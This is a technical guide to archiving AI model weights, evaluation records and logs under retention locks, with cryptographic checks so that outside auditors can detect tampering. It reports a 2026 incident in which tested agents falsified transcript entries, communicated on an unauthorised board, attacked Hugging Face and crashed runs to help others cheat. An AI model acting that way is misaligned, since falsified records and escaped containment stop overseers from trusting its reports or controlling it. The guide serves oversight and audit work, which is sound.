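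### Is it expensive?

The first two plans cost very little compared with training. According to MLCommons, Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 processors for 54 days, or about 21 million processor-hours. At an assumed $2 each, those hours would cost $41 million. Storing the released weights for ten years would cost about 0.001% of that, and storing twenty full states about 0.2%. Keeping every checkpoint would cost about 10% in Deep Archive, while keeping two copies in standard storage would cost $71 million, more than the training itself.

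One published estimate for preserving a retired model is a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with spare copies. This estimate covers only the files needed to run the model. At current prices, storing two copies of 2 TB for thirty years would cost about $1,400 in Deep Archive and $33,000 in standard storage, so the estimate is plausible, even high, for an archive that people seldom open. It is far too low for twenty full states, which would cost about $200,000 over the same period in Deep Archive.

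Thirty-year estimates assume constant prices, but prices may change. Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, reports that demand from AI data centres has doubled the prices of both solid-state and hard drives. The storage company NetApp raised its hard-drive prices by up to 40% in autumn 2026, according to Kovar (2026), in *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent*. Deep Archive still cost about $1 per TB in late November, but a developer that sets a strict ten-year lock cannot delete the files if the price rises. Doubling the storage price would add about $67,000 to the ten-year cost of twenty full states, which a large laboratory could easily afford. The increase for all checkpoints together would be $3.3 million, which is a good reason not to lock them all for ten years.

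Storing two copies of each extra evaluated version in Deep Archive adds about $48 a year, so cost is a weak reason to delete the weights of a released or evaluated model.

### Storing less

*Deduplication* means storing identical data only once, however many packages use it. It works well for parts that rarely change, such as the tokenizer and container images. It probably saves little space on full states from different points in training, because the optimizer will have changed nearly all of their values.

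The savings can be much larger for fine-tuned versions. Xia and colleagues audited runs that used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices for each large matrix it adapts. A matrix of 16,384 by 16,384 has 268 million weights. At rank 16, a typical small setting, the pair trained for it has about 524,000, or 0.2% as many. If that ratio held throughout a 2 TB model, twenty fine-tuned versions would need 2 TB for the shared base plus about 4 GB each, instead of 40 TB. A developer that merges the small matrices into the base before release should also record the merged file's hash, so that an auditor can rebuild the file and check that its hash matches.

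A developer can also store only the differences between one checkpoint and the next, but this is riskier because each set of changes depends on the one before. If twenty checkpoints are stored as one complete file followed by nineteen sets of changes, losing the third file means losing checkpoints 3 to 20. Someone who wants to hide checkpoint 15 could destroy any of the fourteen files before it and call it an accident. The developer can limit the damage by storing a complete checkpoint after every four sets of changes, or by recording every difference against the same complete file and keeping extra copies of that file.

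Files that depend on each other may have locks that end on different dates. For example, a developer might lock a checkpoint sampled during training for two years, then store the released weights as a set of changes to that checkpoint and lock them for ten. If a clean-up script deletes the earlier checkpoint in year three, the released weights become unusable even though they are still locked. A shared file therefore needs to stay locked until the locks on all packages that depend on it have expired.

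At Deep Archive prices, the savings rarely justify this trouble. Halving the size of twenty full states would save about $1,700 a year per copy. A safer way to save some space is to leave the 2-byte weights out of each training sample, since the developer can recreate them by rounding the master copy. That cuts the sample from 14 TB to 12 TB without making it depend on any other checkpoint. The developer should still store released and evaluated weights whole.

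## Write the package and lock it

A strict lock would also preserve a faulty upload, so the laboratory should upload each package under a short lock, check it against the manifest, and only then set the long lock. The steps below are for Amazon S3. They also apply to other stores, with some differences in who can undo what.

### The procedure on Amazon S3

The first step is to create a separate AWS account that holds only the archive. Each account has its own users and its own root user, which has full control over that account. An engineer or AI agent with broad permissions in the training account therefore has none in the archive account unless someone grants them. The training system needs an identity that can upload files and set locks but cannot delete anything, and auditors need a read-only one.

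Next, the laboratory creates a bucket with Object Lock turned on. S3 also turns on versioning, and according to AWS's *Object Lock considerations*, nobody can later disable Object Lock or suspend versioning for that bucket. This step doesn't lock any files. As AWS's *Protecting data with Amazon S3 Object Lock* explains, the bucket also needs a default retention mode and period, which S3 applies to new objects. A default of 30 days in compliance mode, the stricter mode, protects files from the moment they arrive. If an upload goes wrong, the laboratory can delete it after 30 days. Keeping a faulty 14 TB checkpoint in standard storage for that long costs about $322.

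S3 requires a checksum with every upload that sets a retention period. The sender computes this short value from the data, and S3 computes it again on arrival to catch transmission errors. SHA-256 makes sense because the manifest already uses it. But a 40 GB file must be uploaded in parts, and S3 may then store a hash of the parts' hashes, which won't match the file's hash in the manifest.

Checksums also can't reveal that a script skipped a file. The laboratory should list every version in the bucket, compare the names and sizes with the manifest, then download the files to another machine and hash them again. The best time for these checks is before S3 moves the files from standard storage to Deep Archive. The locks stay in force after the move.

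The manifest cannot contain version IDs, because S3 assigns them during the upload. The laboratory should record each file's name, version ID, hash and lock date in a second list, a *receipt*, and lock that too. Without the receipt, an auditor who found three versions of a file could still identify the right one by hashing all three, but retrieving them from Deep Archive might take two days.

Once everything matches, the laboratory extends the lock on each version to its full length:

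```
aws s3api put-object-retention \
  --bucket lab-archive \
  --key run-7/step-90000/weights-001 \
  --version-id EXAMPLE-ID \
  --retention '{"Mode":"COMPLIANCE",
                "RetainUntilDate":"2036-05-22T00:00:00Z"}'
```

Without the version ID, the command applies to the newest version, which may not be the one the laboratory checked. The date is also worth checking twice, because nobody can move it earlier in compliance mode. Typing 2063 instead of 2036 would add 27 years of storage fees. A bucket policy, a set of rules that S3 checks before it accepts a request, can prevent this by refusing any retention period above, say, 4,000 days.

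The last step is a read-back test. S3 can return the retention mode, retain-until date and legal hold status of any version. It can also produce an inventory of the whole bucket, which may take up to 48 hours. To test the lock, someone should try to delete a small dummy file with the same lock settings, giving its version ID. The attempt should fail with the error "403 Forbidden". Nobody should try this on the weights, because if their lock is missing, the test will delete them. A colleague who did not prepare the package should then load the model from the downloaded copy and repeat a few of the recorded tests.

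### Which lock to use

*Governance mode* suits a trial because users with a special permission can shorten or remove the lock. A laboratory can run the whole procedure on a small package, find its mistakes and delete the result the same day. Governance mode would be a poor choice for the audit archive itself, because the managers under audit may be able to grant themselves the permission. AWS expects most customers to use it for their real data, but only because most have no legal duty to keep that data.

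*Compliance mode* suits a duty to keep records for a fixed period, such as the EU code's ten years for model documentation. No user, including the root user, can shorten the lock or change its mode. The main argument against it is that the laboratory can't delete files that turn out to be dangerous, unlawful to keep or wrong, so the trial should come first.

A *legal hold* suits an open investigation because nobody has to guess how long the investigation will last. It works independently of any retention period, so the hold still protects the file if the period ends first, and the period still applies if someone removes the hold first. A user who can bypass governance mode still can't delete a file under a legal hold without first removing the hold. But any user with the legal hold permission can remove it, and a file with no other lock can then be deleted immediately.

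Since September 2026, S3 has also offered *event holds*, for retention periods that start with a future event. AWS's *Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds* (2026) gives the end of a contract as an example, and a model's release also fits. Suppose a laboratory stores an evaluation report in January 2027, before it knows the model's release date. It sets an event hold in compliance mode with a duration of 3,660 days. If it releases the model and lifts the hold on 10 May 2027, S3 keeps the report locked until 17 May 2037, ten years and a week after the release.

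Giving the duration in days is safer, because providers count years differently. AWS counts a year as 365 days when it checks a duration against a bucket's limits, and Google Cloud's *Bucket Lock* counts it as 365.25. The ten years from 10 May 2027 have 3,653 days, so ten of Google's years would end half a day early.

For weights, an event hold can replace a short lock that someone has to keep extending. If the hold's duration is set to 90 days, S3 keeps the weights locked until someone lifts the hold and for 90 days afterward, which gives an auditor time to object. But deleting dangerous weights in an emergency would also take 90 days.

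AWS's *Flexibly control Amazon S3 Object Lock retention based on real business events* suggests letting one identity lift holds and another delete files. In compliance mode, deleting a file then requires two people and a waiting period that neither can shorten.

### One object through a timeline

In this example, a laboratory uploads a file with a 30-day lock (version A) and later uploads again under the same name (version B).

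| Day | What happens | Version A | Version B | What a reader gets by asking for the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Upload with a 30-day lock | Locked until day 30 | Does not exist yet | Version A |
| 15 | Upload under the same name with a 60-day lock | Locked until day 30 | Locked until day 75 | Version B |
| 20 | Delete request without a version ID | Locked until day 30 | Locked until day 75 | "404 Not Found" |
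| 30 | The lock on A ends | Still stored, but deletable | Locked until day 75 | "404 Not Found" |
| 40 | Someone removes the delete marker | Still stored, but deletable | Locked until day 75 | Version B |
| 75 | The lock on B ends | Still stored, but deletable | Still stored, but deletable | Version B |

The second upload neither extends A's lock nor shortens it, and the delete request on day 20 removes neither version.

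From day 20 to day 40, ordinary listings omit the file, and a reader who asks for it gets the same error as for a file that never existed. According to AWS's *Working with delete markers*, the only difference is a line in the reply's header, "x-amz-delete-marker: true", which many programs don't display. A list of all versions still shows A, B and the marker, and an auditor with the version IDs can download A and B. If the list shows neither a version nor a marker, AWS considers the deletion permanent.

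Removing the marker brings back version B, as AWS's *Managing delete markers* describes. Someone could therefore hide a checkpoint while an auditor is browsing the bucket and restore it the next week. The version list would then look normal, and only a request log would show what happened.

### Google, Azure and on-premises storage

All the systems below have a strict lock that users can extend but not shorten. They differ in what the lock covers and in how easily someone can delete everything at once.

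| System | What the lock covers | Who can shorten the looser lock | Limits on extending the strict lock | Deleting everything at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 Object Lock | One object version, with an optional bucket default | Users with the bypass permission | 100 years in total | Possible by closing the account |
| Google Bucket Lock | Every object in the bucket, old and new | Users who can edit the bucket's policy | 100 years in total | Project owner must first remove a block |
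| Google Object Retention Lock | One object | Users with an override permission | 100 years from the current date | Project owner must first remove a block, if Google applied one |
| Azure, container level | Every object in the container (Azure's bucket) | Users who can edit the policy | Five extensions | Azure refuses to delete a storage account that holds locked data |
| Azure, version level | One version, with optional defaults | Users who can edit the policy | Any number of extensions | Azure refuses to delete a storage account that holds locked data |
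| NetApp StorageGRID | One object version, with an optional bucket default | Users with a special permission | A maximum that the administrator can set | The owner controls the hardware |

Google's bucket-wide lock is the hardest to misconfigure, because it also covers objects already in the bucket. It suits documents that share the same retention period. For packages with different end dates, a laboratory needs the per-object lock, which has an "Unlocked" mode similar to governance mode and a "Locked" mode similar to compliance mode. Shortening an Unlocked period requires a separate permission, according to Google Cloud's *Enable and use object retention configurations*.

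Google also places a *lien*, which blocks deletion, on the project that contains the bucket, but a project owner can remove it. For per-object locks, Google Cloud's *Object Retention Lock* says only that Google makes a "best effort" to apply the lien, so the laboratory should list the project's liens to check that it is there.

In Azure, a new policy starts unlocked, and Microsoft recommends locking it within about 24 hours. If a container has a locked default, new files inherit a locked policy. But if an engineer sets a custom retention period for one file during the upload, that file's policy stays unlocked until somebody locks it separately, as Microsoft's *Version-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data* explains. Giving the most important file a longer period can therefore leave it with the weakest protection. Azure's policy logs also don't record changes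 to locks on single versions, so an auditor can't use them to find out who made those changes.

StorageGRID is NetApp's software for running an object store in a company's own data centre. *How S3 Object Lock protects objects in StorageGRID* describes StorageGRID's two modes as equivalent to Amazon's. Unlike Amazon, NetApp lets the system's administrator decide whether users may choose compliance mode. A laboratory that runs its own storage also employs that administrator, which weakens the lock as evidence.

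The evidence that cloud locks work comes mostly from the providers. Microsoft hired Cohasset Associates, a records-management firm, to assess Azure's locks against American rules for financial records, and AWS also cites a Cohasset assessment of its locks. An auditor can reasonably rely on these assessments for ordinary purposes, but they don't cover a particular laboratory's settings.

### Failures and remedies

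Most problems with these archives are likely to come from settings and permissions. An auditor can find many of these problems by comparing the receipt with a fresh list of all versions and their locks.

In governance mode, deleting a locked version from the command line requires an explicit override. AWS's web console adds the override automatically for anyone with the bypass permission, so an administrator can delete a locked version without meaning to override the lock. The receipt then lists a version ID that is no longer in the bucket. Compliance mode prevents this. If the laboratory needs governance mode, it can deny everyone the bypass permission with an organisation-wide policy. The archive account's administrator can't override that policy, but whoever manages the organisation's policies could still change it.

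A lifted legal hold shows as "off" in the file's metadata, if the file still exists. The laboratory should give permission to lift holds to as few people as possible, preferably outside the storage team. AWS describes having the legal team manage the holds while the IT team keeps its usual storage permissions. Adding a compliance-mode lock for the shortest time the investigation could take also helps, because it protects the file for that period even if someone lifts the hold too early.

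Delete markers can appear without anyone intending to hide a file. S3's *lifecycle rules*, which move or delete objects automatically after a set time, can't delete a locked version but can still put a marker on top of it. A clean-up rule copied from another bucket could make the whole archive seem empty. Stores that imitate S3 have the same problem, and Dell has a support article for ECS customers who believe that users can delete locked objects. The laboratory should keep clean-up rules out of the archive bucket, set an alert for new markers, and give auditors each file's version ID as well as its name.

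If a retention period ends before the audit, the file usually stays in place until a person or a lifecycle rule deletes it. An inventory will show any retain-until date that falls before the planned audit. AWS describes how to extend locks automatically, using a weekly inventory to find those about to fall below a minimum length and a batch job to extend them. This covers only current versions. A checkpoint under a delete marker is not current, so its lock would run out. The laboratory can avoid this by building the batch job from the version IDs in its receipts.

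Some objects are unlocked or have a weaker lock than intended. They may have been in the bucket before anyone set a default lock, or the upload may have specified weaker settings, which override the default. S3 then shows no retention date for the version, or the wrong mode. AWS's *Amazon S3 Object Lock* explains how a batch job can lock existing objects, up to billions at a time. For new uploads, a bucket policy can refuse any request that asks for too short a lock. A developer should not apply the same strict defaults to scratch space, because nobody could delete the temporary files that pile up there.

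A lock with an end date also depends on a clock. If an administrator could set the clock ten years ahead, every ten-year lock would appear to have expired. Cloud customers can't set their provider's clock, so this is mainly a risk for a laboratory that runs its own storage. Several products guard against it with a second clock:

- The compliance clock in Dell's PowerScale storage can't be changed manually by the root user. Dell's *System clock and compliance clock* gives the early release of files as the reason.
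- An administrator can start the clock in NetApp's SnapLock only once and can't move it forward afterwards, according to NetApp's *SnapLock feature in ONTAP 9*. This clock stops during power cuts, as NetApp's *Why is there a time difference between system clock and SnapLock Compliance* explains, so locks end late rather than early.

An ordinary server often sets its clock from other computers on the network, so someone could feed it a false time. Veeam, a backup company, considers this hard while the server is running, because common time programs either reject large jumps or correct the clock very slowly. The risk is greater at a restart, when some programs accept whatever time they receive. Veeam recommends configuring them to refuse large jumps at restart too, and using a newer protocol that authenticates the time source. The server's own hardware clock is also accurate enough for locks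 that last weeks or years. The system log may show a fault as a clock that is wrong by many thousands of seconds, and NetApp's *StorageGRID reports an alert as Local clock large time offset* describes a similar warning. If the logs are gone, the remaining sign is that files disappeared before the dates in the receipt.

The most serious failure is someone deleting the whole account. According to AWS's documentation, this is the only way to delete a compliance-mode object before its retention date. The holder of a standalone account can close it in the web console by typing the account number to confirm. If the archive account belongs to a group of company accounts, someone who controls the main account can close it from there. Keeping the archive in a separate account therefore protects it from engineers but not from the company's management.

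After closure, the account holder has 90 days to reopen the account before AWS deletes the contents. Other accounts lose access soon after closure, so an auditor who tries to read one small file every day would notice quickly. But the auditor can't reopen the account. To do that, the laboratory has to contact AWS and pay any outstanding balance within 30 days of closing it.

The remedy is the second copy with another provider, outside the laboratory's control. S3 can automatically replicate locked files to other AWS accounts and regions, but those copies still depend on AWS. S3 also replicates the removal of an event hold, so if the laboratory lifts the hold on the original, the countdown starts on the copy as well. Uploading directly to the second provider avoids both problems. Whoever holds this copy should set its lock separately, with a fixed date, and check the files against the same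 manifest.

Somebody also has to keep paying for the copy. Microsoft warns that if a customer stops paying, Microsoft's normal contract terms on data retention apply even to files under an active lock. The laboratory can reduce this risk by giving the holder the money in advance. Storing 2 TB of released weights in Google's Archive class for ten years costs about $290.

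## Record evaluations and logs so that they are true when locked

If a laboratory locks a false test score, the error stays in the record for ten years. An auditor who confirms that nobody has changed the score may then trust it more than they should.

The laboratory can also mislead an auditor by uploading only some of its genuine results. Suppose it has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 15% of 50 dangerous tasks, and it tests a model with a 20% chance of solving each one. In a single run, the model has a 19% chance of scoring below 15% by luck. If the laboratory runs the test five times and uploads only the lowest score, the chance that the uploaded score is below 15% rises to 65%. The uploaded record is accurate and its hash matches, but it omits the other four runs.

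Staff may falsify the record, and so may the model under test, as one did at OpenAI in July 2026.

### Altered transcripts at OpenAI

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark where the task is to break into software through one particular flaw. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what they did and why.

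Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.

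At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that the agents had falsified. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the investigators' automated search missed some cases. All the falsified entries they found were small, obvious tests of the method. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that they expected to check their transcripts for cheating, though OpenAI had not set up such a check. The investigators saw no agent reason about deceiving human readers, but entries falsified to fool a scorer can also fool an auditor.

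The investigators could not rule out subtler tampering, since a good enough forgery would leave no trace in the transcript. But they expected that agents capable of such forgery would also have left some partly successful attempts, and they found none.

The data also limited the investigation. Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because resets of the agents' computers had erased recent history, and some seemed to end early. The transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. They didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those times.

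The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed no lies in their analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed any. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

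Locked storage could have protected the message board, but not the transcripts. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the system that held the board, so they could have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI made the copy. METR considers this unlikely but can't exclude it. If OpenAI had sent each message to locked storage as it appeared, the agents could not have changed the stored copy. A lock would not have prevented the 96 falsified transcripts, because the agents altered the information before it reached the record.

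### Who can write to the record

The laboratory should capture records with a system that neither the tested model nor the testing team can write to, and that sends each record to locked storage as it arrives. The model's requests and actions should pass through a gateway outside its test environment. A recorder then copies everything that passes through the gateway into the archive account, where it has no permission to delete. The security team, or another group outside the testing team, should run the recorder. The testers can read the records and add comments as new entries.

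The July incident supports this separation. Some agents realised they could edit the logs inside their own test environments, but they correctly concluded that these were not the authoritative copy. The investigators found no agent that had edited a real transcript afterwards, but the agents did interfere with a part of the system that supplied information to the transcripts. The laboratory therefore has to protect both the recorder and everything that feeds it.

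Comparing a record with a second source can reveal false entries that got into it. An outside service that a model contacts usually has its own log. For example, Hugging Face says it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts match that account. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reports a similar check on a recorder for AI agents. In one deployment, the recorder's log of model calls exactly matched the model provider's log in all thirteen time periods compared.

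To prevent the testing team from choosing which results to report, the recorder should number each run before the model loads. An auditor who finds runs 1, 2, 3 and 5 can then ask about run 4. The team should also lock a short plan that states the tasks, the number of attempts and which attempts will count. The team could still run the test secretly on another machine, but large models need many processors, so the cluster's job records would probably show it.

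The laboratory should also pause a safety test if the recorder fails. Seyedkazemi Ardebili designed NovaFabric to drop some events if necessary rather than let recording delay the agent, which makes sense for a product with customers waiting. In a safety test, the same design would create an incentive for the model to overload the recorder.

Logs of customer traffic are harder to keep in full because they are large and contain private information. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, suggest recording hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller logs that fewer people can read. If a customer later produces a conversation, an auditor can check it against the hash. But the auditor can't use hashes to discover a harmful conversation that nobody has reported.

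### The gap between an event and its lock

Since standard object stores don't let users append to a file, the recorder has to collect events into batches and upload each batch as a new object. Until the upload finishes, the events exist only on the recorder, where an intruder could change them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) calculates a similar delay for a system that periodically publishes a short value computed from its records. At one event per second, the delay is 100 seconds for batches of 100 events and about 17 minutes for batches of 1,000.

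Uploading in short batches costs little. A recorder that uploads every ten seconds for 30 days creates 259,200 files. At Deep Archive's rates, retrieving them all quickly would cost about $26 in request fees.

An intruder who takes over the recorder can falsify everything it records from then on, however short the gap between recording and locking, but can't change the batches already in locked storage. Auditors therefore need to know when a takeover began, so the recorder's own administrative log should go to the archive too.

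An auditor can use the store's creation times to measure the delay between an event and its storage. With ten-second batches, an event at 14:03:10 should be in an object created at about 14:03:20, and the laboratory should explain any much longer delay.

*Sequence numbers* help an auditor notice missing entries. The recorder numbers events as they arrive, so if the archive contains entries 4,117, 4,118 and 4,121, two are missing. This method has three weaknesses:

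- If the log stops at 4,118, nobody can tell from the numbers whether there was ever a 4,119. The recorder should therefore write a closing entry with the total count, even after a crash. An entry every minute during quiet periods also helps, because it distinguishes an idle model from a broken recorder.
- An event that never reached the recorder has no number. The program that runs the model should keep its own count of requests, and the two counts should match.
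- Someone who controls the recorder can renumber a batch before uploading it. An auditor could detect this only if somebody else already had a copy of the original numbers or hashes.

A hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, shares the first weakness. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted an entry at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain revealed the change at nine positions but not at the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash.

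A closing entry would have helped in the OpenAI investigation. The investigators could not tell how many of their transcripts had ended early, and they did not know why a large group of agents had all stopped at the start of 12 July.

### What an evaluation record contains

Ojewale and colleagues list what an investigator needs to trace a model's behaviour, including a checksum of the model, the versions of its code and data, its prompts and settings, its test results and who approved its release. For a safety test, the laboratory also needs to record how it ran and scored each attempt. A record might look like this:

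```
run            0412, registered 2026-05-03 08:55 UTC
plan           50 tasks, 5 attempts each, all attempts count
started        2026-05-03 09:10 UTC
ended          2026-05-03 21:42 UTC
weights        7c1e...04ba   (list of files as loaded)
runtime        16b7...f0e3   (serving image)
system prompt  c94f...72b1
tasks          5ae0...d917   (full text of all 50)
tools          90bd...1c26   (command line, browser)
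sampling       temperature 1.0, limit 64,000 tokens
scorer         3f7a...e812   (code)
attempts       250 planned: 238 finished, 9 crashed,
               3 stopped by staff
raw outputs    e2c8...5b3f   (list of 250 files)
score          43 of 250 attempts passed
log entries    1 to 96,204
```

The values with dots are shortened hashes, and the files they refer to should be in the archive too.

**Weights.** In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and advertised the model's second place on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare anonymous answers from two models. The ranked model was a different version, which Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta had described that version as experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

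If LMArena had published a hash of the weights beside the score, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have found the mismatch in minutes. But the hash would have to come from someone who saw the files, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can report the released model's hash while answering the leaderboard's questions with another model. In a laboratory's own tests, the recorder should therefore compute the hash from the files the server loads.

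With a record of the prompts, tools and sampling settings, an auditor can tell whether the laboratory gave the model a fair chance to show a dangerous skill. A model may fail a task because it had no browser or because its answer hit a length limit. Sampling settings also matter because they control how random the choice of each word is.

**Tasks and scorer.** The record needs to describe how the laboratory scored a benchmark, because an auditor can't tell from the benchmark's name. The agents at OpenAI had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the test to check whether they had used the intended flaw, but OpenAI's version did not. The benchmark's developers also estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. An auditor who learns years later which tasks were impossible can recalculate the score only if the record has the exact list of tasks and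 a result for each. If the scorer is itself an AI model, the record also needs a hash of its weights.

**Raw outputs** let an auditor apply a better scorer to old answers. The laboratory should also keep the model's written reasoning, even though Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude it from their recorder, noting that its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it. Most of these problems are smaller for a developer that tests its own model. At OpenAI, the investigators learned from the agents' reasoning why they attacked Hugging Face, and the agents showed little interest in altering that reasoning.

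**Failed and discarded runs.** An attempt may crash because a machine is faulty, or because the model damaged its test environment while trying to escape it. Some of the OpenAI agents crashed their own runs in experiments intended to help other agents cheat. A team that throws out crashed attempts as technical failures could lose its best evidence of misbehaviour. The record should include every crashed attempt and, if the team left it out of the score, the reason.

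**Time.** Every action needs its own time, in addition to the start and end of the run.

### Four designs for AI records

A laboratory doesn't have to design its recorder from scratch. Besides the three systems already mentioned, it could use the small software library described in *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026), which links each conclusion to its evidence and uses a hash chain to reveal later changes to the record.

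| Design | What it captures | What its tests measured | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Trails, Ojewale and colleagues | Events from training to deployment, plus approvals and exceptions with reasons | No attack tests; a working prototype | False approvals; a complete rewrite of the log |
| AuditWeave, Nakrani | Sources, searches, data changes, model outputs, decisions and human sign-offs | Detected all 2,000 edits, deletions, insertions and reorderings; 22 microseconds per event | False entries at capture; a complete rewrite of the log |
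| NovaFabric, Seyedkazemi Ardebili | An agent's model and tool calls, file and network activity, approvals and software versions | Detected all three kinds of tampering tested; on average, recorded 65% of the kinds of evidence each test scenario called for | False records signed by someone with the key; activity it does not capture |
| Agent Flight Recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues | What the agent proposed, which checks it passed, who approved it, what ran and what changed | Detected all edits, deletions, reorderings and rival versions of the log; 48 microseconds per event | Actions that bypass the recorder; entries written after a takeover |

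The perfect detection rates mostly confirm that the software computes hashes correctly, as Nakrani acknowledges. In the AuditWeave trials, nobody changed an entry and then recalculated the hashes after it, though anyone who controls the storage could do this. Agent Flight Recorder detected rival versions of a log only when it published values from the original on a public blockchain. A retention lock also prevents someone from replacing the log, but only once the log has been uploaded.

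None of these tests included an agent that, like the agents at OpenAI, tried to falsify information before the recorder received it. Such an agent could produce a false log with valid hashes and signatures.

The failures that Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports are more useful to a laboratory than the detection rates. An early version of NovaFabric appeared to work but recorded no network activity, file changes or human approvals. Seyedkazemi Ardebili noticed only after comparing the records with a list of what each test should have produced. In a later trial, the server confirmed 41,774 uploads but added none of them to its index, because the index database had no tables. The records were safe, but an auditor who searched the index would have found nothing.

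NovaFabric's filter for removing passwords and other secrets also destroyed three harmless items that auditors depend on. In every run, it removed the source code version, a file's hash and the run's identifier. The filter has since been fixed, but a laboratory that redacts records before locking them could make such a mistake permanent. It is safer to encrypt and lock the original, then redact a copy for people who should not see the secrets.

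For tests of AI agents, I would start with Agent Flight Recorder's list of fields, because it separates what the model proposed from what ran. The laboratory would need to add the model's reasoning and the evaluation details. Approvals and exceptions could follow the format Ojewale and colleagues propose. NovaFabric can store its records under S3 Object Lock in compliance mode, but its author still calls it experimental.

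Bindschaedler and colleagues consider hash chains and write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit. That is reasonable if the auditors trust the people who run the recorder. An outside auditor has less reason to trust them, since they work for the same company as the managers under audit.

These fields also make records easier to search. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated incidents, a text search for the safety check that had examined a harmful action returned 79 entries, only one of which was correct. A search by field returned only that entry. The scenario was artificial and the comparison was with a very plain log, but even a much smaller improvement would probably help investigators with 1,300 long transcripts.

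Before each series of tests, the laboratory should check the recorder with a scripted dummy agent that makes, say, 100 model calls, runs 50 commands and changes 10 files. The script should also crash one run and try to alter some records. Someone outside the testing team can then compare the locked records with the script. If any action is missing or recorded incorrectly, the laboratory should fix the recorder before it tests the real model.

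## Let outsiders detect a change or a loss

Auditors will accept a retention lock as evidence only if they trust the company that enforces it. They can't inspect Amazon's software, but most will trust Amazon because it gains little by falsifying a customer's records. The problem is much worse when the audited company runs its own storage. Google, for example, trains the Gemini models and sells cloud storage. If it kept its audit archive in its own cloud, it would control the locks, the clock and the answers to the auditor's queries.

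Locks enforced in software give little protection against a dishonest operator, as Oprea and Bowers point out in *Authentic Time-Stamps for Archival Storage*. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider it impractical to stop such an operator from altering or destroying records in its own custody, so they try to make any alteration detectable. In both papers, the operator regularly gives outsiders a short value computed from its records. If the operator later changes the records, they will no longer match that value.

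### One hash for the whole file

Software can cut a 2 TB file of released weights into 31,250 chunks of 64 MB and hash each one. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 15,625. After 15 such rounds, a single hash remains, called the *root*. This structure is a *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle.

An auditor who has the root can check one chunk without the other 31,249. The auditor hashes the chunk, joins the result to the neighbouring chunk's hash, hashes the pair, and continues up the tree. The laboratory supplies one 32-byte hash for each of the 15 levels, so the proof takes 480 bytes, plus a note of which hash goes on the left. If the last result equals the root, the chunk is genuine.

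For a single file, the tree is mostly a convenience, since a plain list of all 31,250 hashes is only 1 MB. The tree matters more for long logs. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype needs about 3 KB of data to prove that an event is present, while a hash chain might need 800 MB. Chains still suit records whose exact order matters, such as the actions of an agent during a test.

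### Who signed the root, and when

A root doesn't show who computed it. The laboratory can add a *digital signature*, which it computes with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. The laboratory then can't disown the root unless it says that someone stole the key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, offers a free tool for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe its format, which is a manifest with one signature over the whole list. The signature sits in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change. Signing a package takes one command:

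```
model_signing sign example-model/step-90000
```

By default the tool uses Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived certificates tied to the signer's identity. This reduces the risk of someone stealing a long-lived key and signing false files with it. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue in the OpenSSF format, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025).

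The coalition suggests hashing parts of files when a model is extremely large. A laboratory whose software signs only whole files can save its Merkle tree roots in a small file inside the package, so the signature covers them too.

A signature shows who makes a claim, but the claim may still be false. It also can't reveal changes made before signing. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends signing during training and checking the signature each time someone uses the model. The coalition adds that it is worth signing again at publication, because an insider could alter the model between the two signings.

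A signature also doesn't prove when it was made. In 2028 the laboratory could sign a new root and date it 2026. A *timestamping authority* prevents this by adding the time to a hash that the laboratory sends and signing the two together, without ever receiving the file.

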